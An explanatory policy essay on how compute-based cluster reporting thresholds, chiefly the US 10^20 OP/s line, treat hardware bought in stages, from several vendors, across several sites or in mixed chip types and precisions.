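# Counting Compute Toward a Reporting Threshold When Clusters Grow in Stages or Come from Several Vendors

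## What a cluster-size threshold is and why separate purchases are hard to count

A cluster-size threshold is the amount of computing capacity above which a law or regulation requires someone to report a group of connected computers to a government. The best-known one, in the United States, is 10^20 operations per second (OP/s), roughly the combined speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Suppose a company wants 110,000 of these chips. It buys 40,000 from one supplier in spring, 40,000 from a second in autumn and 30,000 from a third the following year. No single order exceeds 40 percent of the threshold, and the company crosses it only with the third and smallest delivery.

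A company may split its purchases for ordinary reasons, because buildings, grid connections and chips arrive in stages and one supplier may not have enough chips for a large order. But a company trying to hide a large cluster could buy the same way, and its orders would look the same. Whoever administers the threshold therefore needs an aggregation rule, which specifies which separate systems, purchases or owners to add together before comparing the total with the threshold.

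### Chips, servers, clusters and vendors

An accelerator chip is a processor that does very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the work of training an AI model (the stage in which the model learns from data) and of running it afterwards. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations per second (OP/s) at the 16-bit precision common in training. Dividing 10^20 OP/s by that rate gives the figure of 100,000 chips. The three purchases come to 4 × 10^19, 4 × 10^19 and 3 × 10^19 OP/s, for a total of 1.1 × 10^20 OP/s.

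A server is a single computer that holds several accelerators, often eight, along with ordinary processors, memory and network ports. At eight per server, the 110,000 chips in the example fill about 13,750 servers. A cluster is a set of machines networked so that they can work on one computing job. The network lets the company train one very large model across its servers, which would otherwise be separate computers.

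A vendor is any supplier of computing capacity, including chip designers, server assemblers, resellers, and cloud providers, which keep the machines and rent out time on them. Cloud providers make a customer's total computing capacity harder to count. A customer could buy 80,000 chips and rent another 30,000, and records of chip sales to that customer would not include the rented ones.

### Why governments ask about clusters

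Developers need large clusters to train the most capable models and to serve them to many users at once. The American cluster threshold is paired with a threshold for models, set at 10^26 operations over a whole training run. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 OP/s would perform that many operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Training runs usually get less than half of the theoretical maximum out of the hardware, so a month is more realistic. One of the 40,000-chip purchases alone would take two and a half times as long. The cluster threshold therefore identifies companies that can train a very large model quickly, but a company with a smaller cluster can still train one over a longer period.

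Clusters are also easier to detect than software, which anyone can copy in secret. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws up to 70 megawatts, at 700 watts per chip, before cooling and networking. It needs a building, a power supply and hardware from a handful of specialized manufacturers. An official can in principle learn about a cluster while it is still under construction, before there is a model to examine.

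The US government gave a different justification, based on military supply. In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President collect information on whether American industry can support national defense. BIS wanted to know how many US companies were developing "dual-use foundation models", planned to, or had the hardware to do so. These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by making it easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. BIS argued that the information would let the government judge whether to stimulate development, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military suppliers, and what to prepare for if adversaries used them.

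### Whether computing power is the wrong thing to measure

Critics object that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in its October 2024 *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* that some models that take enormous computing power to train may pose no threat, while a better-performing model that takes less could be far riskier. It asked BIS to set thresholds by performance instead and to revise them as capabilities change. It cited as a precedent the draft guidelines of the AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, which recommended assessing models by what they can do.

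This problem is less serious for a threshold that triggers reporting than it would be for one that decided which models a company may release. Under the 2024 proposal, a company over the threshold would email BIS, BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions were to cover security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behavior out of a model. The answers would therefore have included the evidence about performance that the Center for Data Innovation wanted, and computing power would have determined only who received the questions. For clusters, it is hard to see what else could have determined this, since a company would have had to report plans up to six months ahead, before there was a model to test.

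This reply answers only part of the objection, because a developer that gets strong results from a modest cluster stays below the threshold and never hears from BIS. Developers above the threshold also have to spend time answering BIS's questions, which BIS expected to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. The law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) that a company that failed to comply could face a fine of up to $10,000 or its staff up to a year in prison. The Center for Data Innovation objected to the trigger, but it accepted that collecting industry data would help the government understand the industry's strengths and vulnerabilities.

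### The US reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

The reporting duty began with President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The reports had to include each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The Secretary was to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date. Until then, the duty covered clusters that had a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI, met a minimum network speed and had all their machines in a single data center.

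BIS sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. It said in the Federal Register that the survey went to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, so a firm that owned hardware but trained no models had to report, yet may not have received the survey. In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the survey as a pilot.

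That announcement accompanied the 2024 proposed rule, which would have turned the one-off survey into a standing obligation. US persons, including companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, would have had to notify BIS each quarter if they acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster above 10^20 OP/s, or planned to within six months. BIS kept the order's capacity figure but changed the network test and dropped the single-data-center condition. A company that had reported once would have had to keep filing for seven more quarters, even if it had nothing further to report.

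BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It did not explain the range, which is oddly wide for an agency that had run a compulsory survey of the leading developers eight months earlier. BIS expected the number to grow as the technology spread, and noted that the Secretary could limit the growth by revising the thresholds.

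Comments on the proposed rule closed on October 11, 2024. In mid-November, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed. On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. This removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. BIS never issued a final rule, so the quarterly reporting system never took effect.

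On December 19, 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill with its own reporting threshold, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It would have required anyone who owned a data center with 10^20 OP/s of co-located machines to report the facility's location and the owner's name, with fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to comply. Chip sellers and cloud providers would have had to identify foreign customers and their beneficial owners, but not American customers, even one buying from three vendors. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended in January 2025.

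### The position in December 2026

No US law in force requires a cluster's owner to report it based on its computing capacity. The closest rule is an export control, the 2026 remote access rule, under which BIS requires licenses for certain data centers that supply computing power to Chinese companies.

The main federal AI proposals of 2026 would not fill the gap, because their duties apply to models and the companies that develop them. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would put heavier duties on those that spend at least $1 billion or $10 billion on AI development and also meet a revenue test. The bill's aggregation rule applies to spending, and counts a developer's together with that of its affiliates over the preceding 36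 months. The summary lists no report on clusters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, as also concerned with developers' transparency, incident reports and outside verification. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators have been working on a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models.

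Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act goes further toward what critics of compute thresholds wanted. It would define a frontier model by what it can do, with no fixed compute threshold, as the law firm King & Spalding explains in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Under Executive Order 14409, the White House has a separate, voluntary arrangement for testing models before release.

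Several bills would require data centers to report, but they measure electricity or water. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) would require yearly environmental reports from operators of AI data centers above 50 megawatts. A second Warner bill, again according to King & Spalding, would require any data center of 25 megawatts or more to disclose its water and power use, whether or not it runs AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8488* (2026) would require developers of AI-focused data centers to disclose certain information before they build. At the state level, MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 6265* (2026) describes a similar proposal for annual reports on water and electricity.

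These bills would cover the company in the example sooner than a compute threshold would. If it put its first 40,000 H100s in one building, the chips alone could draw 28 megawatts, enough to exceed Warner's threshold with the first purchase. All 110,000 could draw 77 megawatts. An electricity meter also measures the combined power use of chips from every vendor, so no one has to compare invoices. But power use is a poor measure of computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt and a data center full of ordinary web servers uses power too. A regulator reading the reports would learn that a large facility exists but would have to guess what is in it.

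None of this is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January will have to start again. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) suggests that the House will seriously consider the 50-megawatt report once Democrats take control that month.

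The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires larger data centers to report on their energy use. Neither law makes owners report clusters above a set computing capacity, and no other country appears to have a law in force that does.

### Five questions for an aggregation rule

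The 2024 proposed rule would be an incomplete starting point for a government that revives the reporting duty. It fixed some details of the arithmetic, such as counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it did not cover affiliated companies or whether a customer that rents a cluster "possesses" it. Deciding whether the company with 110,000 chips has crossed the threshold requires an aggregation rule that covers five points.

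1. Which machines belong together? The three purchases might sit in one hall, in two buildings on the same campus, or in different states with a fast link between them.
2. In which unit does the total come out? The example assumed identical chips. Three vendors are more likely to deliver three different models, and each has several speed ratings depending on the precision of the arithmetic.
3. Over what period do purchases count? The orders were spread over more than a year, and by the time the last chips arrive the company may have retired some of the first.
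4. Whose capacity is it? A subsidiary could place the second order, a joint venture the third, and a cloud provider could own machines that only this company uses.
5. Who does the counting? The company knows its own total but may prefer not to report it. Each vendor knows what it sold, at most 40,000 chips, and has no view of the other two orders.

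## What counts as one cluster

Whether the company with 110,000 H100s has crossed the threshold depends on where one cluster ends and the next begins. If its three purchases form three separate clusters, it has nothing to report.

Governments have written three kinds of test for what counts as one cluster, and the same hardware can pass one and fail another. Machines pass a co-location test if they are in the same place, a network test if a fast enough network connects them, and a joint-use test if their operator runs them as a unit.

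### Location, network and joint use

For machines to count as one cluster, section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 14110 required them to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking" faster than 100 Gbit/s (100 billion bits per second). This covered one large hall but left out a second site, however good the connection to it. Section 4.2 does not define a data center, so two buildings on one campus could be one data center or two.

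The order also used this definition for foreign customers of US cloud providers. By default, a customer's model counted as potentially useful for cyberattacks if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the definition. A model trained across two data centers, each below 10^20 OP/s, would not have counted, even if its training took more than 10^26 operations.

The 2024 proposed rule removed the order's single-data-center condition and tripled the network speed, covering machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" in its Federal Register text. BIS did not explain either change. Removing the condition widened the definition, so two campuses in different states could have counted as one cluster. The higher speed would have excluded machines in one hall with 200 Gbit/s between them, which the order counted.

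The 2026 remote access rule has a joint-use test for what it calls linked data centers, meaning facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. A test like this can cover sites any distance apart and excludes neighboring buildings that run unrelated work. But to apply it, an official has to know how the owner operates the sites, which an equipment inventory does not show.

### "Transitively connected" as a procedure

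The word "transitively" appears in both the order and the proposed rule. It means that two machines can belong together without a direct link, as long as a chain of links runs between them. Any workable network test needs this, because servers in a data center normally connect to switches and seldom to each other. An official could apply the test in four steps:

1. Draw a point for every machine and every switch.
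2. Draw a line between two points wherever the link between them is faster than the limit.
3. Find each group of points that the lines connect, directly or through other points.
4. Add up the computing capacity in each group and compare each total with 10^20 OP/s.

Mathematicians call these groups connected components. If machine i has capacity c_i, a group G has capacity C(G) = Σ c_i, summed over the machines in G. The owner must report if any group has a capacity above 10^20.

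Suppose a company has three halls, A, B and C, with 45,000, 40,000 and 30,000 H100s. At about 9.89 × 10^14 OP/s per chip, their capacities are 4.45 × 10^19, 3.96 × 10^19 and 2.97 × 10^19 OP/s. Fast links connect A to B and B to C. A and C have no direct link, but both connect to B, so all three halls form one group with about 1.14 × 10^20 OP/s, which is 14 percent above the threshold of 10^20 OP/s.

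Without the cable linking halls B and C, halls A and B form one group with 8.41 × 10^19 OP/s, and hall C is a separate group with 2.97 × 10^19. Both groups are below the reporting threshold, so the company has to report its 115,000 chips only if the cable is in place.

The table compares the three tests for this company. It assumes that the network limit applies to each link between halls and that the machines inside each hall easily meet that limit.

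| Arrangement of the three halls | 2023 order | 2024 proposed rule | Joint-use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data center, 400 Gbit/s links | Over | Over | Over if the owner runs them as a unit |
| One data center, 200 Gbit/s links | Over | Under | Over if the owner runs them as a unit |
| Three data centers, 400 Gbit/s links | Under | Over | Over if the owner runs them as a unit |
| One data center, no link to hall C | Under | Under | Under |

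### What the network test leaves open

BIS did not specify whether the 300 Gbit/s minimum applies to one link, to one machine's total or to the total between two sites. The choice rarely matters inside a modern data hall. A server with eight H100s typically has a 400 Gbit/s port for each chip, so it meets the minimum both per port and in total (3,200 Gbit/s). The choice does matter for a server with eight A100s, the previous generation, which typically has 200 Gbit/s ports. Its total of 1,600 Gbit/s is enough if the minimum applies to machines. If the minimum applies to links, none of its ports is fast enough, and the server would not count as connected to any other machine.

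The choice matters more between sites, because long-distance connections usually bundle many channels, and the bundle can carry far more than 300 Gbit/s even if each channel carries less. Adding up the channels seems closer to the purpose of the rule, since the total determines how fast two sites can exchange data. But a large data center's connections to the public internet may also add up to more than 300 Gbit/s. If those count, almost any two large data centers are connected, and all of an owner's sites become one cluster. BIS may have meant the phrase "data center networking" to exclude internet connections, but it did not define the phrase, and it wrote only "networking" when it described the same threshold in the preamble.

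It is also unclear whether a connection counts if it carries no computing work. A company might use a fast link between two halls only for backups, or lay fiber for a later phase and leave it unused until then. The proposed rule measures a cluster's computing capacity as a theoretical maximum, which suggests that BIS cared about what the machines could do. On that view, a working link counts regardless of what it carries. It is less clear whether fiber with no equipment at either end counts.

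The 300 Gbit/s threshold is very low compared with the network capacity inside a hall. Hall A's 45,000 ports can carry a total of 18 million Gbit/s, but a single 400 Gbit/s link to hall B is enough for the two halls to count as one cluster, whether or not they could train a model together.

### The argument for counting separate sites together

The case for dropping the co-location condition runs as follows:

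1. Machines at separate sites can do one computing job together.
2. The purpose of the threshold is to find owners who can do a job of a certain size.
3. An owner's sites should therefore count together, wherever they are.

Whether separate sites can do one job is an empirical question, and the hardest case is training a single large model. The developer gives copies of the model to many groups of chips, and each group works through its own share of the data. *Agora* (2026), a proposal for training over the internet, explains that all the copies exchange results and apply the same update before any of them starts the next step, so a slow connection anywhere can hold up every chip. *Agora* says ordinary large-scale training assumes a fast network with a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable stock of hardware under one operator. A company that buys from several vendors may already lack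 identical chips, even at a single site.

Distance adds delay because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of optical fiber, or half a millisecond to travel 100 km. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), a simulation study from the fiber maker Corning, states that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometers can significantly reduce how fully a developer uses its chips. It also states that nobody had yet measured the effect systematically.

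Limited bandwidth can cause even longer delays. The Corning study puts current large models at around 10^12 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, a full set of updates is 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which takes 53 seconds to send at 300 Gbit/s. A training step usually lasts seconds, so two halls with a link just above BIS's limit would be idle most of the time if they exchanged a full set of updates at every step.

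### Evidence from training across several sites

The largest developers already train single models across several sites. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models on chips at several campuses. Google did so as early as 2023 with Gemini Ultra. Its report on the model, quoted by a commenter under the LessWrong post *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, describes the network between its data centers as fast enough for ordinary synchronous training, in which all copies of the model update together. Slides from ICML, a machine learning conference, list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as further examples and show a group of Google data centers in Iowa and Nebraska with about 100 km between sites. According to *PowerScale* (2026), Microsoft's "AI superfactory" splits one model between sites, which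 requires constant high-bandwidth communication.

*PowerScale* favors having sites in places short of power each train on their own data and synchronize with the others only periodically, so that long delays do less harm. A link that is inadequate for exchanging updates at every step may be adequate for this, so any fixed network speed is a rough guide to whether two sites can work together.

Figures for the efficiency lost are scarce, and academic tests are small. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a testbed of 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three data centers, less than a thousandth of the number in the three halls. The researchers connected the data centers with an optical network that had predictable delay and no data loss, because slow shared links between data centers substantially degrade training. They thought the dedicated high-bandwidth networks others had proposed were impractical.

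Developers who have to split their purchases have a reason to put up with these problems. *CrossPipe* (2025), which proposes a way to schedule training across data centers, notes that cloud customers often cannot get a large block of chips in one region and have to take them in several. Such a customer may intend from the start to run the separate sites as one.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is more optimistic about distance than *GeoPipe*. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, worked out how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites on a 4,800 km fiber network, and judged it technically feasible. This is a design study, so it is weaker evidence than a completed run. Counting the sites as one cluster would also make little difference under a reporting threshold of 10^20 OP/s, because each site would exceed it alone.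 Each would have about 435 megawatts, enough for roughly 300,000 H100s even if cooling and other equipment took half the power. The definition of a cluster matters most for owners whose sites are individually below the threshold.

For longer distances, Aigazine's *Decentralized AI Training* reports that Nvidia showed its Nemotron-4 340B model could train across data centers 1,000 km apart without meaningful loss. I would give this less weight than Google's production runs because it is a secondhand account of a vendor's demonstration.

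For now, a network test that leaves out volunteers' home computers would miss little. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil calls it almost impossible to train a frontier model over a network of ordinary computers, though the article says several small data centers might manage it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that such training is technically feasible at the frontier and growing about twentyfold a year, but says its organizers probably won't gather frontier amounts of computing this decade. A typical home connection uploads at 60 Mbit/s, one five-thousandth of BIS's limit. One global run of this kind, INTELLECT-1, produced a model with 10 billion parameters, about a hundredth of the size in the Corning study.

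The evidence is good for data centers with fast private networks and one operator, at distances of around 100 km, but only suggestive beyond that. The lack of efficiency figures matters less because the threshold uses theoretical maximum speed, which already ignores losses within a single building. If a rule discounted compute spread across separate sites, a discount of about 12 percent would bring the three halls back down to 10^20 OP/s.

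### Work that needs no connection between sites

Much of a developer's computing consists of separate jobs. When a model answers users, one server or a small group handles each request, and sites in different states can share the load over ordinary connections. A developer can also run many small experiments side by side.

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 separate training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's took. Lee expects another Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, to be capable of more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. A developer can use this capacity to run more experiments as well as bigger ones, and 23 separate runs could be done equally well in 23 unconnected buildings.

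This is a reason to doubt that the size of a single job is what matters. A government worried about one very large training run should leave an unconnected hall C out of the total. But if it worries about how much research a company can do, or how many copies of a model it can run at once, it should count all the company's chips, including hall C's 30,000, whether or not they are networked together.

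The 2024 proposed rule measures capacity "for AI training". But developing a model also takes experiments, and some training resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Separate sites can generate these attempts, so a network test would understate what some owners can develop.

Counting an owner's sites together wherever they are also creates a problem, because "able to do one job" sets no clear limit on distance. If 100 km is close enough and 1,000 km may be, a large cloud company's data centers across a whole continent could be a single cluster. The company would report one total, and the government would learn less about each site than it would from separate reports. A rule could avoid this by using the combined total to decide whether the owner must report, then requiring the owner to list each site's location and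 capacity.

### Where researchers draw the boundary

Pilz and colleagues had to settle the same question to build a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. They considered four boundaries: a single building, a campus, a fixed distance such as 2 or 5 miles, and no distance limit, so that any system able to train large models would count. They chose the campus. A single building would have split systems that span several well-connected buildings, and they did not know most systems' locations precisely enough to use a fixed distance. With no distance limit, they would have had to judge each system by its network, which public reports almost never describe. They still found it hard to check whether a system was on one campus, and marked 20 entries as unclear and another 8 as probably spread over several sites.

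A government would not have these problems to the same degree, since it can make owners disclose addresses and network plans. But another choice by Pilz and colleagues would also suit a government's count. They included systems with enough chips but inadequate networking, because an owner can upgrade the network fairly easily, usually for 10 to 20 percent of the system's total cost. If connecting an isolated hall costs so much less than filling it with chips, its isolation today is weak evidence of what the owner could do next year. However, the estimate covers the network within a system and does not include fiber between distant cities.

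Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters uses a similar boundary, "a continuous campus without significant physical separation", but only some of the entries have fast networking. A separate field records whether an entry is a single cluster. Epoch AI fills in "yes" when its source clearly implies one connected system on one campus and nothing suggests otherwise, so the classification depends heavily on how a company worded its announcement.

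Epoch AI dropped networking from the definition it uses for its newer database of data centers. The database defines a data center as one or more buildings near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, with the same hardware owner or facility operator. The buildings "may or may not be networked together". This definition suits the evidence, which comes largely from permits and satellite images. Satellite images can show cooling units, generators and cleared land, but not the cables between servers.

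Epoch AI could not have grouped sites by location alone. While researching one site of Meta's Prometheus data center, in a business park in New Albany, it found Amazon and Microsoft data centers in the same area, so a test based only on distance would have put three competitors in one cluster. For sites that belong together despite being far apart, Epoch AI has a separate field that names the wider project, such as Stargate. It has filled in this field for 17 of 96 data centers. Anyone using the data can add up a project's sites or count them separately.

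Outside observers are also most likely to miss the sites where the definition matters most. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. It warns that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. Hall A, the largest of the three, would probably be below 100 megawatts even with cooling and other equipment, since its chips draw 31.5 megawatts.

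### A draft treaty with a much lower line

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set the threshold for a "covered chip cluster" at about 16 H100s. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under their draft agreement, every covered cluster would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22.

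A cluster is covered if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or of memory. One H100-equivalent of computing capacity is the capacity of one H100 chip, counted here as 989 trillion operations per second (OP/s). Sixteen equal 1.58 × 10^16 OP/s, about 1/6,300 of the American threshold. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, so a set of slow chips with a lot of memory can also be covered.

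The draft counts chips as one cluster if they meet any of the three tests: they are in the same place, the bandwidth between their machines adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or their operator has networked them to perform workloads together. The 2023 order required both co-location and a fast network, so a machine that lacked either one was outside the cluster. Under the draft, three servers with eight H100s each are a covered cluster if they are in the same building, even with no cable between them. The draft also defines bandwidth as a sum over the connections between machines, which settles one of the points that BIS left open.

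Scher and colleagues chose 16 by working backward from the training limits. At 8-bit precision and half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. The chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and a home internet connection is slower than 25 Gbit/s. The limits also have to be low enough that nobody can easily spread a banned run over many exempt sets of chips. For the same reason, the draft forbids owners of exempt chips from combining them into a covered cluster or rotating them among sites to evade monitoring.

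A lower threshold is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that finding those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They call their numbers best guesses and accept that the threshold might have to fall to 8 chips. If algorithms kept improving at their past rate, the size of cluster that needs monitoring would shrink to a third every year, which is one reason the draft also restricts AI research.

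The co-location test in the draft has no ownership condition. If three unrelated tenants each keep one eight-chip server in a rented hall, the servers form a covered cluster. The test can work when inspectors monitor the building, because they see all the machines in it, whoever owns them. It would not work if owners had to report, because each tenant would have to count the other tenants' machines.

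## How to add up different chips

The company with 110,000 H100s could find its total by multiplication because its chips were identical, but large buyers often own a mixture. The major AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks use several generations of Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2. AMD and Huawei sell rival accelerators. A simple count of chips would be a poor measure of a mixed fleet, since one of the newest chips counts as between four and nine H100s, depending on the unit. The choice of unit can therefore determine whether the owner has to report.

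### Precision and sparsity

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, usually 16, 8 or 4 in AI work. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* explains that longer formats are more precise but need more storage and computing, and that developers have been moving to shorter ones. Halving the number of bits typically doubles how many operations a chip can do per second, so every chip has several speeds, one for each format it supports.

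NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers. Both figures assume sparsity, a shortcut in which two of every four parameters in a model are zero and the chip skips them. The listed figures include the skipped operations, which a dense rating leaves out. A footnote in an earlier data sheet from NVIDIA (2024) gives dense speeds as half the listed ones, which works out to 989.5 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits.

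Dividing 10^20 OP/s by each dense speed gives the number of chips needed to reach the American threshold. The table also gives this number for Rubin, a newer chip now in full production, based on NVIDIA's published dense speeds.

| Precision | H100 speed (trillion OP/s) | H100s needed | Rubin speed (trillion OP/s) | Rubins needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989.5 | 101,000 | 4,000 | 25,000 |
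| 8-bit | 1,979 | 50,500 | 17,500 | 5,700 |
| 4-bit | none listed | – | 35,000 | 2,900 |

An owner of 60,000 H100s is 41 percent below the reporting threshold if the chips are counted at 16-bit precision and 19 percent above it at 8-bit precision. For Rubins, which come in racks of 72, the threshold could be from 40 to about 350 racks, depending on the precision.

Vendors also differ in which speed they advertise. Qualcomm (2025) usually quotes dense figures, so adding them to the H100's listed figures would mix dense and sparse speeds. An official cannot correct for this by halving every sparse figure, because the dense speed is not always half the sparse one. Rubin's highest advertised speed is 50,000 trillion OP/s, a sparse 4-bit rating, but its dense 4-bit rating is 35,000 trillion.

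### What the 2024 proposed rule settles

The Federal Register text measures a cluster by its theoretical maximum "for AI training, without sparsity", so the total uses the chips' dense ratings.

Under a note to the rule, a multiply-accumulate (D = A × B + C) counts as two operations. Data sheets follow the same convention, so an official can use the dense figures as printed. If BIS had counted each multiply-accumulate as one operation, an owner would need 202,000 H100s to reach the threshold at 16 bits.

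BIS gave "integer or floating-point operations" as examples of what to count. Integers are whole numbers, and floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the scale. Naming both stops an owner from arguing that a chip built for integer arithmetic has no capacity. But it doesn't settle which speed to use for chips that are much faster at one than the other. For the GB300, a 2025 chip, the supercomputing specialist Lockwood lists 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit floating-point operations per second and only 165 trillion dense 8-bit integer operations. A cluster would reach the threshold at 20,000 of these chips using the floating-point speed, or about 606,000 using the integer speed. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests that BIS wanted the higher speed.

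The rule names no precision, and "for AI training" allows at least three readings:

- **16-bit.** This was common in training when Biden signed the order, and it gives the familiar figure of about 100,000 H100s.
- **Whatever developers currently train with.** Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes that models trained before 2019 typically used 32-bit numbers, and major labs now use 8-bit ones. On this reading, the owner of 60,000 H100s could cross the threshold without buying anything.
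- **The fastest format that a chip's maker offers for training.** NVIDIA labels Rubin's 4-bit speed of 35,000 trillion as a training speed, so 2,900 Rubins would be enough.

### Total processing performance

BIS had already dealt with much of this problem in its export controls, which rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

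TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of dense multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, and the 2 turns each of them into two operations. The bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication, so a chip gains nothing by adding up its results in a longer format. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs are summed. For the H100:

- at 16 bits, 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
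- at 8 bits, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The two figures agree because the speed doubles when the bit length halves. Dividing the threshold of 10^20 OP/s by a trillion and multiplying by 16 bits gives 1.6 billion TPP. (The 2026 remote access rule has a far lower limit of 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).) Converting at 8 bits would give 800 million, so the TPP figure can't be used to tell which threshold BIS had in mind. But a government that uses TPP can choose the precision once, when it sets the number, instead of arguing over it for each model of chip.

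Newer chips do not always follow the doubling pattern. A Rubin has a TPP of 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 or 4 bits. A GB300 has 40,000 at 16 or 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits. For such chips, BIS says to use the highest value. This can overstate what a chip adds to training. Lockwood considers the GB300 clearly optimized for inference, and an owner who trains on it at 8 bits gets no benefit from its 4-bit speed. But the instruction gives each chip a single number, which an owner cannot reduce by promising to avoid one of the formats.

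An older US measure shows how a fixed precision can become a poor basis for comparing chips. In 2006 BIS replaced its formula for rating computers, which counted operations on short numbers, with one that counted only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the old formula rated machines built from cheap, widely available processors as highly as special-order supercomputers. At 64-bit precision, a Rubin does 33 trillion operations per second, half as many as an H100, and a GB300 does 1.3 trillion, about a fiftieth of the H100's rate. A threshold based on the 2006 formula would therefore count both newer chips as less than an H100.

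### H100-equivalents

TPP figures mean little to most readers, so researchers often use H100-equivalents instead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them are about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used this unit to add up chips from five vendors and reported a world total of more than 15 million.

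Epoch AI chose 8-bit speeds because developers now use them widely for both inference and training. It says the choice rarely matters, since halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. Rubin is an exception. It counts as 8.8 H100s at 8 bits but 4.0 at 16 bits, the precision Scher and colleagues used in their draft treaty. A law written in H100-equivalents would therefore have to name a precision.

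It would also have to name a version of the H100. The figures so far are for the SXM version, which fits into specialized servers. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists a PCIe version, made for ordinary expansion slots, with a dense 16-bit speed of 756.5 trillion operations per second. It would take 132,000 of those to reach the threshold.

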